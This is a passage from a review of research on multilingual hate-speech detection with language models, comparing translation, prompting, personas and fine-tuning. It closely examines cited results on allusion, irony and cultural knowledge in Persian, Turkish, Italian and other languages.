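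*Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta, tests whether translating posts into English makes toxic ones easier to detect. It uses human-labelled posts originally written in 17 languages, not including Urdu. Its main measure is AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic post higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers compared the best available combination of translator and English classifier with the best ready-made classifier that read the original and had not been trained on similar posts. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages. The AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.75 to 0.96 in Turkish, but fell from 0.92 to 0.89 in Arabic. Against classifiers trained on posts from the same source, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

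Four of translation's 13 wins, those in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, need to be set aside because both methods scored below 0.5. In Tamil, for example, the original scored 0.42 and the translation 0.44. Both methods also scored below 0.5 in Hindi and Hebrew. A classifier that consistently does worse than guessing suggests a fault in the labels or the scoring. If the labels were reversed, the original would have beaten the translation in all four languages where translation won. The other nine wins are convincing, and nearly all are in languages with a lot of text online.

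The part of the study closest to the Urdu experiment used Llama-3.1-8B to translate posts and classify them, with no labelled examples. The model was slightly more accurate on translations overall, and more accurate on them in six of seven low-resource languages. This supports the Urdu team's assumption that the English label is more often right, at least for a small model. But the seven languages with the least text in the study include all six with scores below chance (the seventh is Amharic), so the evidence is weakest for the languages of most interest here.

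### Evidence for the original wording

GPT-3.5 did worse at labelling slurs against gay and transgender people after translating them into English. *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (Chan, Nguyen and Joshi, 2024) tested the model on posts in Italian, in Chinese and in a mixture of English and Tamil. The model labelled each post, translated it, and then labelled the English version.

| Language | F1, original | F1, translation | Recall, original | Recall, translation |
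|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Chinese | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| English–Tamil | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

F1 fell in all three, mainly because the model caught fewer hateful posts. It missed 11% of them in the original Italian and 32% in translation, while precision barely changed. For English–Tamil, the model flagged fewer posts after translation, and precision rose from 0.28 to 0.35. The paper also reports that kappa for Chinese fell from 0.59 to 0.25, but this looks like a mistake in the table. The second figure is identical to the one for English–Tamil to four decimal places, and the precision and recall for Chinese imply a kappa of about 0.50.

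Native speakers looked at some of the misclassified posts and found translation errors. GPT-3.5 turned *ricchione*, a southern Italian slur for a gay man, into "rich man", and *busone*, a northern insult, into "big bus". In the Tamil post, "9" was a code for a transgender person, and the model wrote "9 out of 10". No reader could recover the insult from these translations, so the translation caused the misclassifications, not the classifier's lack of cultural knowledge. A better translator would avoid such mistakes. GPT-3.5 was already old in 2024, so its errors with common Italian slurs are a poor guide to current systems.

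Wang and colleagues tested seven newer models that can read images, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, on hateful and harmless memes. The memes came from six datasets, in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They used Google Translate to translate each caption into the other five languages. Every model's F1 score was highest with the original captions.

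The drop occurred whichever language they translated into. Performance was also worse on memes that started in English when their captions were translated into, say, Arabic. The tweets that Hasan and colleagues translated show the same pattern, which suggests that some of the "English advantage" there came from the English tweets being the originals.

It is less clear how much the meme experiment shows about translating a whole post, because the researchers left any words inside the picture untranslated. A model might therefore see an English caption beside Arabic writing, and the mismatch could have caused errors. Two native speakers per language pair rated 50 translated captions for accuracy of meaning on a four-point scale. German into English scored a perfect 4.0, Arabic 3.75, Bengali 3.0 and Spanish 2.9. If performance dropped even for German, lost meaning in the caption cannot be the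 whole explanation. However, the German results are unreliable because the error rates in the paper correspond to a test set of only 19 memes.

Wang and colleagues also translated the instructions. Without labelled examples, prompts in the meme's own language lowered the average F1 of five of the seven models, so the data are less favourable to such prompts than the paper's summary, which recommends them. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed (0.667 to 0.671), while GPT-4o mini fell from 0.62 to 0.55. On Arabic memes, the Arabic prompt made GPT-4o mini much stricter. It wrongly flagged 57% of harmless memes, up from 22%, and missed 7% of hateful ones, down from 14%. Keeping a post in its original language therefore doesn't mean that the instructions should be in that language too.

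### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared translation with. In *Translate, then Detect*, the benefit of translation depended heavily on how well a ready-made classifier did on the original posts. Excluding six languages with scores below chance, translation changed the AUC by no more than 0.03 in Arabic and Spanish, where the classifier already scored 0.88 or more on the originals. It raised the AUC by 0.09 to 0.21 in the other eight languages, where the classifiers scored lower on the originals.

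The languages that models read worst also tend to be those they translate worst. When the Meta researchers held the classifiers fixed, translation helped more in languages with more text online and better translation systems. A platform therefore cannot assume that translation will help most with low-resource languages. It may help most with mid-resource languages such as Ukrainian or Turkish, which have good translation systems but had few good classifiers of their own.

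The kind of post also matters. The toxicity datasets in the Meta study contain a lot of general abuse, and threats and common insults usually have English equivalents. The slurs in the Italian and Tamil posts had equivalents too, but the translator could produce them only if it interpreted the slurs correctly. None of these experiments separates allusions or religious formulas from ordinary abuse, so an average gain from translation could hide a loss on the posts that concern the critics.

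Originals should do better relative to translations as models become more skilled, and Chan and colleagues have the most direct evidence of this. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on labelled posts, once with originals and once with translations. F1 rose for both versions, but the originals' lead grew in two of the three languages, from 0.06 to 0.10 in Italian and from 0.04 to 0.14 in English–Tamil. In Chinese it shrank slightly, from 0.06 to 0.05. A classifier that has learned the task can apparently make more use of the original wording.

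## Experiments that vary the prompt

A platform without enough labelled posts for fine-tuning can still rewrite its prompt. Researchers have varied the definition of hate, the examples, the reasoning steps, the country or persona named in the prompt, and the prompt's language. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour et al., 2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering eight non-English languages.

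### Prompted models and trained classifiers

Ghorbanpour and colleagues tested four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Aya-101 and BloomZ-7B) with 14 zero-shot prompts and several few-shot ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned two much smaller multilingual models, mDeBERTa and XLM-T, on labelled posts. Both kinds of system then labelled 1,000 to 2,000 real posts per language, along with functional tests, which are short sentences that each check one ability, such as handling negation or recognising a harmless use of a slur. The table gives macro-F1 for the better fine-tuned model and the best combination of model and prompt. Turkish had no functional tests.

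| Language | Real posts, fine-tuned | Real posts, prompted | Functional tests, fine-tuned | Functional tests, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Portuguese | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Hindi | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Arabic | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| French | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Italian | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
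| Turkish | 0.93 | 0.82 | – | – |

On real posts, fine-tuning beat prompting by a wide margin in Spanish and Turkish and by a few points in Hindi, Italian and German. Prompting did slightly better in the other three languages. The researchers apparently picked the best prompts by their scores on the test posts, which overstates how well prompting works, since a platform has to choose its prompt in advance.

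Prompting did better than fine-tuning on every functional test, but this was partly because the fine-tuned models did badly. Their scores of about 0.25 in Hindi, Arabic and French suggest they flagged almost nothing. They may have learned this from training data in which only 11% to 23% of posts were hateful.

Ghorbanpour and colleagues suggest that prompting does worse than fine-tuning on real posts because these depend more on culture than functional tests do. But the training and test posts came from the same datasets, so the fine-tuned models could also have learned how one team of annotators applied the labels. XLM-T's score in Spanish dropped from 0.83 on real posts to 0.68 on functional tests, which fits either explanation.

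The strongest argument for prompting is that it reduces the need for labelled data. The researchers retrained XLM-T on 10 to 2,000 labelled posts to see when it would outperform the best prompt. XLM-T needed roughly 100 to 200 posts in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. In Portuguese, Arabic, French and Italian, prompting still matched or outperformed it at 2,000 posts. Many communities have no dataset of that size. The prompted models were also small, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

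Prome, Tamiti and Barua (2025), in *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection*, also report a good result for prompting, this time combined with translation. They translated Bengali, Hindi and German posts into English with Google Translate and gave them to Llama 2-7B. One of their six prompting methods, which works around the model's safeguards, matched or beat neural networks trained on labelled posts, including in Bengali and Hindi. However, the networks were simple and probably easier to beat than XLM-T. The paper also describes fine-tuning Llama 2 on 500 posts, so the prompt may not fully explain the result.

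### Definitions and examples

Ghorbanpour and colleagues published their Spanish results prompt by prompt. The table shows zero-shot macro-F1 on real posts for two of the models.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the comment is hateful | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Ask the model to classify it as hateful or non-hateful | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Define hate speech first | 0.62 | 0.42 |
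| Define hate speech, toxic language and offensive language | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Give the model the role of a community moderator | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ask whether the comment entails "this statement contains hate speech" | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Adding a definition to the plain question raised Llama's score by 22 points and lowered Qwen's by 20. The definition's content probably explains little of Llama's gain, because rewording the question as a classification task helped just as much and added no information about hate speech. The entailment prompt was Qwen's worst in Spanish but its best zero-shot prompt in Arabic and French. Qwen scored 0.19 with it in Spanish, less than it would have scored by answering "yes" to everything (about 0.29), so it may often have failed to answer in the required form.

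In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke published definitions into 14 elements, such as whether the target is a group or an individual and whether the definition mentions possible consequences. They tested definitions of varying detail on three models and three datasets. The choice of definition affected performance differently across models, so a platform cannot assume that a more detailed definition will help.

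Labelled examples have a clearer advantage because they show what the annotators counted as hateful. Ghorbanpour and colleagues added up to five hateful and five harmless posts from the training data to each prompt. On real posts, the best few-shot prompt raised macro-F1 over the best zero-shot prompt by 10 points in German, 6 in Turkish and 4 in Spanish, but lowered it by about 3 points in both Arabic and French.

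The effect of examples also depended on the instructions around them. In Spanish, Llama scored 0.48 with ten examples and a simple request to classify the comment, below its best zero-shot score of 0.63. When the prompt also listed steps for analysing the comment, the score rose to 0.69. Ten examples can show a model what is generally considered offensive, but they can cover very few of a community's allusions.

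### Step-by-step reasoning

Those prompts asked the models to identify a target, decide whether the language attacked it, and then reach a conclusion. However, they also told the models to answer only "yes" or "no", and the researchers capped answers at ten tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models had no room to write out any reasoning. A prompt that asked for an English translation before the label had the same limits, so its results do not show the effect of translating posts first.

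Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues (2026), in *From Triage to Impact*, did let models write out each step. Their benchmark, published in October 2026, contains 1,200 Persian posts from X and Instagram, divided equally between offensive language, hate speech, dangerous speech and harmless content. The models work through seven steps:

1. Sort the post into one of the four categories.
2. Identify the target and the aspect of identity under attack.
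3. Name the tactic, such as dehumanisation or a conspiracy theory.
4. Identify the moral values that the post appeals to.
5. Quote the words that support these answers.
6. State the harmful narrative that the post implies.
7. Rate the severity on a four-level scale and describe the likely impact.

For the first step, macro-F1 ranged from 0.48 for Qwen3 30B Instruct to 0.83 for Grok 4.6. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 0.80. This is a good result for prompting in a language with limited labelled data, since two native speakers who labelled a sample of the posts agreed on the category 81% of the time.

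Severity was harder to rate, and no model's macro-F1 exceeded 0.59. Kalhor and colleagues compared the ratings models gave after working through the earlier steps with those they gave directly from the post. They measured agreement with the reference labels using weighted kappa, which penalises a rating more the further it is from the reference.

| Model | Kappa, direct | Kappa, after steps | Macro-F1, direct | Macro-F1, after steps |
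|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Kappa rose for all eight models, for some by a lot. Macro-F1 rose for five models, though only by less than a point for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 Instruct, and fell for the other three. The steps seem to have brought ratings closer to the reference without always making them match it exactly. Part of the difference between the two metrics may also come from the scoring, because the kappa figures exclude posts for which a model gave no valid severity rating, while the macro-F1 figures include them.

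A bigger problem is that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the reference labels using the same seven steps. A model that follows those steps may agree more with Gemini just because it uses the same procedure. People checked only 100 of the 1,200 posts. On those, Gemini's severity ratings agreed very closely with the final human labels by weighted kappa (0.96), but its macro-F1 was only 0.69.

Gemini also supplied the keywords for finding new posts, and the team dropped posts that its annotation prompts did not place in the intended category. This process would tend to exclude allusions that Gemini does not understand, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether reasoning helps with such allusions.

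Models trained to reason at length had no consistent advantage. DeepSeek R1 beat its non-reasoning counterpart V3 at sorting posts into categories (0.75 against 0.69) but did worse on severity, with or without the steps. Reasoning can help a model combine the details it detects in a post, but it may lead to the wrong answer if the model cannot interpret a reference.

### Naming a country, language or culture

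A short cue about where a post comes from might help the model use the right background knowledge. Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Personified*, tested this on FlanT5-XXL and GPT-3.5, both now old. They used 1,580 English posts, each labelled by annotators in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Singapore. Before each post, they added a sentence saying that someone had made the statement in one of these countries.

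FlanT5-XXL agreed more with the annotators of all five countries when the prompt named their country, and the effect was largest for South Africa. GPT-3.5 remained closer to annotators in the three Western countries than to those in South Africa and Singapore. Masud and colleagues compared the answers to each prompt only with annotators from the country it named. To show that the model was using local knowledge, they would also have needed to check that naming South Africa improved agreement with South Africans more than with, say, Australians.

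They also told GPT-3.5 each post's language, using 500 posts each in Arabic, French, German and Hindi. The table gives kappa between the model's labels and the human labels.

| Posts | English prompt | English prompt naming the language | Prompt in the posts' language | Same, naming the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| French | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| German | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
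| Hindi | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

With English prompts, naming the post's language raised kappa by 0.04 to 0.13. The text of an Arabic post already shows that it is in Arabic, so the cue added no new facts. It must have changed either how the model used the information it already had or how strict it was. In both cases the improvement is easy to make, since platforms usually know a post's language.

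A general instruction to take culture into account worked less well. Three of the 14 zero-shot prompts in the study by Ghorbanpour and colleagues included an instruction to consider the idioms and norms of people who speak the post's language. One of these three scored highest in only 2 of the 59 combinations of model, language and test type. If all 14 prompts had been equally good, the three would have scored highest in about 13. On the Spanish functional tests, the basic version of this instruction scored lower than the plain question for all four models, and Qwen's macro-F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.49. An instruction to consider cultural context does not specify which parts of that context matter.

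In *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization* (2025), Zahid, Roy and Das translated comments from five languages into English and asked three models to guess where the hateful ones came from. DeepSeek-Coder named the right place for 63 of the 265 hateful comments it detected, and Llama 2 for 37 of 94. The study did not test whether naming the place improves moderation. Its scores also look faulty, since they imply that two of the models wrongly flagged every harmless comment while missing many hateful ones.

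Models can also be too sensitive to a cue. Masud and colleagues gave FlanT5-XXL prompts with an invented percentage of annotators who had called a post hateful. On average, the model flagged 45% of posts when the stated figure was 0%, and 81% when it was 100%. A change in labels after a country cue is therefore weak evidence of cultural knowledge unless the new labels also match that country's annotators better.

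### Personas

In persona prompting, researchers tell the model to judge a post as a particular kind of person would. When Masud and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, it flagged 46% of posts as a man and 58% as a non-binary person. It flagged 56% with a white persona and 64% with a black one. Its agreement with the majority label (kappa) was between 0.48 and 0.61 for all the personas, and 0.52 without one. Because the researchers compared the answers with the majority label, they could not tell whether the black persona's answers matched those of black annotators more closely.

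The effect of persona prompts is clearer when the personas are political. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) selected 400 personas with relatively extreme political positions and had models look for hateful content in each role. The personas changed precision and recall in line with their politics but left overall accuracy much the same. This is consistent with a persona mainly making the model stricter or more lenient.

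In larger models, the effect of a persona can depend on which group a post attacks. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B flagged more posts when given left-wing personas than right-wing ones, whichever political group the posts targeted. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B were more sensitive to hate against the persona's own side. These models had evidently learned something about how partisans react. A platform could use that to anticipate disagreement over a post, but moderating with a single persona would favor that persona's side.

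A persona can change the labels even if it contains no information about any culture or community. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that answers differed between personas based on Myers–Briggs personality types.

How much political personas affect the results varies a good deal between models. In *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), they made little difference to IDEFICS-3, a model that processes images and text. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) found that Gemma3-4B strongly tended to label tweets as offensive with all four political personas and in all three prompt languages, even when the persona was supposed to play down offence.

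*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared heavily safety-trained models with "uncensored" ones that had little such training. The safety-trained models were more accurate (69.0% against 64.1%) and harder to influence with political personas. The models may have differed in other ways, so safety training may not be the reason for these differences. Both groups had serious trouble with irony.

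### The language of the prompt

In the GPT-3.5 experiment, writing the prompt in the post's own language lowered agreement in all four languages. Part of the drop came from unusable answers (222 of 500 for Arabic and 131 of 500 for Hindi), because the researchers reduced kappa in proportion to them. Without that penalty, kappa for Arabic would have been about 0.25 instead of 0.14, still far below the 0.58 with an English prompt. In a more recent experiment with memes, Wang and colleagues also found that most models did worse with zero-shot prompts in the meme's language.

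The result may depend on the model. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested nine prompting strategies on four open models in 27 languages. The models rated translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to maths problems from 1 to 5. They did not moderate posts, so the study is only an analogy to content moderation. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers, which should receive high ratings.

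Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average rating by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points. Gemma had given unusually low ratings with the basic English prompt, which may account for much of its increase. But the models also differed in how their ratings correlated with human ratings of translations involving African languages. Among the strategies with published figures, translated instructions gave Gemma its highest correlation (0.46) and Aya its lowest (0.22).

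Across all the tasks, the choice of strategy explained 1.2% of the variation in ratings and the choice of model explained 8.7%. Differences in how strategies worked across models explained another 5.6%. For translations in well-resourced languages, the models agreed moderately on which strategies produced higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.46), but in low-resource languages they hardly agreed (0.04). Likewise, in the Spanish moderation results, one definition helped Llama but hurt Qwen. A platform that changes its model would therefore need to test its prompts again. This matters most in low-resource languages, which also have the fewest labelled posts for testing.

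### Knowledge that models have but do not apply

A prompt that only reminds a model about culture can help if the model already has the relevant knowledge. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, tried to separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge. They collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories and tested models on each in two ways. A direct question asks, for example, whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat, which would imply that his wife is unfaithful. A "trap" hides the taboo in an ordinary request, such as asking for advice on wrapping the hat. The model fails if it goes along with the request and produces an offensive answer.

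The table shows the results for questions in English.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the taboo and respected it | 27% | 29% |
| Knew the taboo but broke it | 68% | 63% |
| Did not know the taboo and broke it | 3% | 5% |
| Did not know the taboo but avoided breaking it | 1% | 3% |

In Chinese and Spanish too, the models knew but broke between 49% and 76% of the taboos, so failing to use what they knew was a much bigger problem than not knowing it. But the figures probably overstate what the models knew. The table lists more than 90% of the taboos as known to GPT-4o-mini and to Qwen3-8B, yet they answered only 76% and 70% of the direct English questions correctly, respectively.

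Asking in a language associated with a culture closer to the one in question did not reduce violations, and several models produced more of them. This is another reason to doubt that a prompt in the local language will bring out local knowledge.

The traps test chatbot answers, and this gap may affect moderation less because a moderation prompt asks outright whether a post is hateful, which is closer to the direct question about the hat. But when a post contains an allusion, nothing in the prompt indicates which knowledge the model needs. A model could explain the Indian insult "shuttlecock" when asked about it and still miss it in a post.

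He and colleagues tested fine-tuning as a remedy. Training Qwen3-8B on further traps with safe answers cut its violation rate from 68% to 22%, but its accuracy on the direct questions fell from 76% to 69% because it began to treat acceptable things as taboo. In a moderation system, that would mean more false positives. They then added training questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. With the combined training data, the share of taboos that the model both knew and respected in English rose from 29% to 75%. The model probably had much of the knowledge already but needed training to use it.

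## Error analyses of allusion, irony and historical reference

A model can score well on average and still fail on nearly all of the few posts that depend on shared knowledge. To find such failures, researchers have to mark which hateful posts rely on allusion or irony and score those posts separately. Bokaei and colleagues did this for Persian in ParsHate, published in September 2026.

### Finding allusions without a keyword search

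Many hate-speech datasets begin with a search for slurs on a list. Allusions don't contain the listed words, so few of them appear in the results, and a model can score well on these datasets by learning the list.

Bokaei and colleagues started from an archive of 1% of each day's tweets, which held 29 million Persian tweets after they removed retweets, duplicates and very short posts. For each year from 2013 to 2022, they drew 500 tweets at random and another 500 using an existing Persian hate classifier, which gave every tweet a probability of being hateful. They took 50 tweets with a probability below 0.1, 50 between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up to 1. They used the classifier only to select tweets, and annotators labelled all the tweets in both samples.

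The randomly sampled half of ParsHate is not biased towards any particular vocabulary. The other half, selected using a classifier's scores, adds enough hateful tweets to study but over-represents hate that the classifier can recognise. A tweet whose allusion the classifier missed went into the large pool of low-scoring tweets and had little chance of selection. Only 7% of the hateful tweets in ParsHate are implicit, but the true share on Twitter may well have been higher.

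The annotators also recorded how each implicit tweet conveyed its hostility. The table includes the F1 scores of a Llama 3 model that the researchers fine-tuned on ParsHate. The test-set counts are estimates based on the published percentages.

| Strategy | Share of implicit hate | Annotator agreement (kappa) | Tweets in test set | F1, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural or historical reference | 48% | 0.43 | about 21 | 0.02 |
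| Sarcasm or figurative language | 36% | 0.55 | about 16 | 0.04 |
| Other indirect strategies | 16% | 0.58 | about 7 | 0.05 |

On explicit hate, the same model scored 0.84.

### What the scores measure

The test set contains about 21 references, so finding one gives a recall of 5%. The differences in recall between the three strategies therefore amount to about one tweet. The order of difficulty was the same for a fine-tuned Gemma 3, but it was tested on the same few tweets, so this adds little evidence.

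The paper also does not make clear what counted as a success. In a set made up only of hateful tweets, every flag is correct and precision is 100%. The paper reports a precision of 5.3% for Llama 3 on implicit hate, so the researchers must have counted something else as well, but they do not explain what. They also give two figures for Llama 3's overall F1 on implicit hate, 0.03 in the text and 0.044 in a table.

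In the error breakdown, Llama 3 called 83% of the misclassified implicit tweets harmless. It recognised the other 17% as hateful but named the wrong target or an incomplete list of targets. If the F1 scores also count these target errors as failures, the model flagged about a fifth of the implicit hate as hateful, rather than the 3.7% implied by its published recall.

Implicit tweets make up 7% of the hate in ParsHate but about 31% of the hate that Llama 3 missed, so the model was roughly six times as likely to miss an implicit tweet as an explicit one. This comparison is more reliable than the F1 score of 0.02, which may exaggerate the gap.

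GPT-5, which had no labelled examples, did worse overall than the fine-tuned Llama 3 (macro-F1 0.68 against 0.79). Only 22% of the hate it missed was implicit, which Bokaei and colleagues take as a sign that it recognised more implicit hate. But GPT-5 also had lower recall overall, and missing more explicit hate would lower that percentage even if it recognised no more implicit hate. It caught at least one allusion that both fine-tuned models missed, a joke about "Hassan the key-maker", meaning former president Hassan Rouhani, whose campaign symbol was a key.

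### A tweet about Chávez's mother

One tweet that both fine-tuned models let through tells certain people to stop talking about religion, because "when they hug Chávez's mother, this whole crowd is all the same". None of the words is abusive. To understand the tweet, a reader has to know that Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then president of Iran, embraced the mother of the Venezuelan leader Hugo Chávez at her son's funeral in 2013. It also helps to know that conservative Islamic rules forbid a man to touch a woman outside his family. With that background, "they" refers to Iran's rulers, and the writer is calling them all hypocrites.

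The models read the tweet in Persian, so translation did not cause this error. The English version keeps the name, the hug and the sneer, so someone who remembers the funeral would probably understand the tweet in either language, as Grice's theory predicts.

Knowing the story is still not enough to decide whether the tweet is hate speech. ParsHate counts hostility towards political groups as hate, and 76% of its hateful tweets have political targets. But a platform might reasonably treat an accusation of hypocrisy against a government as criticism.

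Some of the other labels would be a poor basis for removing posts. In one tweet, a user recalls that the captain of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, received a medal. The user then vows never to forgive or forget "this flight", apparently a later disaster. The annotators labelled this implicit hate. Their guidelines give another example, a tweet in which the user hopes that "they" will not repeat November 2019, which Iranians associate with the violent suppression of protests. A platform that removed such posts would silence people who object to state violence. The tweets used to calculate Llama 3's low score therefore include some that a platform may be right to leave up.

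The guidelines also separate hate from threats of violence, which makes some tweets hard to classify. In one tweet, a user asks "British-bred mullahs" what colour of rope they would prefer, an allusion to hanging. The annotators labelled it hate and Llama 3 did not, but a moderator could just as well have classed it as a threat.

### Why native labels were not enough

Llama 3 still missed most of the implicit hate after fine-tuning on about 8,000 posts labelled by native speakers, a common suggestion for models that lack cultural knowledge. However, only about 175 of those posts would have been implicit hate, and just over 80 would have contained a cultural or historical reference, spread over ten years of events. Learning that a rope stands for hanging does not help a model interpret a reference to Chávez's mother. Because 93% of the hateful examples were explicit, the training mostly taught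 the model to recognise openly hostile language. A dataset with many examples of each allusion might work better, but researchers would first have to find those examples.

Bokaei and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned Llama 3 could mark the words that made a tweet hateful. Its F1 was 0.58 on explicit hate and 0.14 on implicit hate. It marked nothing in 80% of the implicit cases it got wrong. One example was a remark that Ebrahim Raisi, another former president, "gives off a sense of killing" when he speaks angrily.

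Models also did worse on older tweets. A Llama 3 model trained on a different Persian dataset, with tweets from 2020 to early 2023, had an F1 of 0.88 on ParsHate tweets from 2022 but 0.58 on those from 2013. GPT-5's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.60 over the same years without such training, so the Llama model's drop might not be fully explained by the names and events it may have missed from the earlier period. Hate was also less common in the early tweets, and that alone lowers F1.

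Studies of other languages found similar problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models often misclassified dehumanising Bangla sentences that contained no profanity. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) found that training on one language helped least in another when the hate depended on culture or history. Scores on Kalhor and colleagues' Persian benchmark are much higher, but they don't contradict these findings, because Gemini helped to select the posts and wrote the reference labels.

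### What native speakers miss

ParsHate's three annotators were all women aged 25 to 35 with graduate degrees who had lived in Iran for more than 20 years. Despite these similar backgrounds, they disagreed on 38% of the tweets with a cultural or historical reference, compared with 27% of the sarcastic or figurative ones. Some were probably still at school when Ahmadinejad attended the funeral. A group that included older people, or Persian speakers from Afghanistan, might have recognised other references and disagreed even more.

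Because the annotators discussed their disagreements, the final labels draw on the knowledge of three people. It would be fairer to compare a model with one annotator working alone, who would also miss some of the references. A single Persian-speaking moderator reviewing a post for a platform would miss some too.

In some French online groups, people write *Suédois* ("Swedes") as a sarcastic code for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *ToxiFrench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini misread a comment about "teachers and Swedes" as a remark about prices, and that a human annotator who did not know the code would probably make the same mistake. Hiring native speakers is therefore not enough if none of them knows the group that uses the code.

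### Irony and false alarms

Prompted models often make the opposite mistake with irony and flag harmless posts. In ParsHate, GPT-5 flagged a tweet that sarcastically called Iran's 2015 nuclear deal such a great agreement that "we're still searching for its results". The annotators read the tweet as criticism of a policy. GPT-5 may have detected the sarcasm but misclassified it as hatred of a group.

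*SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) tested this more directly in Turkish. They collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a popular discussion site, and three native speakers labelled each for hate and sarcasm. One harmless sarcastic entry replies "minibus drivers and taxi drivers" to the question of whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world. In a hateful one, the writer pretends to sympathise with Syrian refugees who need a day at the beach.

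GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B received a Turkish prompt that defined hate speech but gave no examples. BERTurk, a much smaller Turkish model, had been fine-tuned on an existing Turkish hate-speech dataset. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Hate caught, not sarcastic | Hate caught, sarcastic | Harmless flagged, not sarcastic | Harmless flagged, sarcastic |
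|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 82% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 76% | 42% | 60% |
| BERTurk, fine-tuned | 79% | 37% | 14% | 15% |

Sarcasm doubled GPT-4.1's false-positive rate but hardly changed BERTurk's. BERTurk instead missed most of the sarcastic hate. The prompted models seem to have detected hostility behind friendly words but often failed to identify its target. Many of their false positives were political comments. The rates would be lower on a live platform, because the sample came from titles chosen because they were likely to attract hostility towards Greeks, Jews or refugees. A platform that switched from a fine-tuned classifier to a prompted LLM would still miss less hate but wrongly flag more jokes.

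A different prompt might reduce these errors. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) reports that Llama-70B misclassified ironic and culture-dependent Brazilian comments when the prompt only defined hate, but labelled them correctly when the prompt also used a moral framing. Some of the comments required political knowledge, for example that "myth" refers to former president Jair Bolsonaro. The paper presents this as a qualitative finding, so the size and reliability of the effect are unclear.

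Sarcasm causes errors in English too. In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) gave three models a short prompt with no examples and 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos that had attracted a lot of bullying.

| Model | F1 | Recall | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.86 | 84% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.82 | 88% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 72% | 2.2% |

These are good results for such a simple prompt, but the models missed comments that mocked people indirectly. GPT-4.1 passed "every time I see you in the hospital I smile", and Claude 3 Opus passed "Send this man back to Arkham", which refers to the asylum in the Batman stories. Claude 3 Opus almost certainly had this knowledge and probably failed to apply it, just as models broke taboos they could identify.

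The comments were overwhelmingly in English, with some in Arabic and Indonesian, and Muminovic reports no scores by language. He lists mixed-language slang among the models' weak points but gives no counts or examples. The two annotators relied partly on translation tools and outside speakers for the non-English comments. The study offers useful evidence on sarcasm in English but very little evidence on moderation across languages.

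### Codes that models can work out

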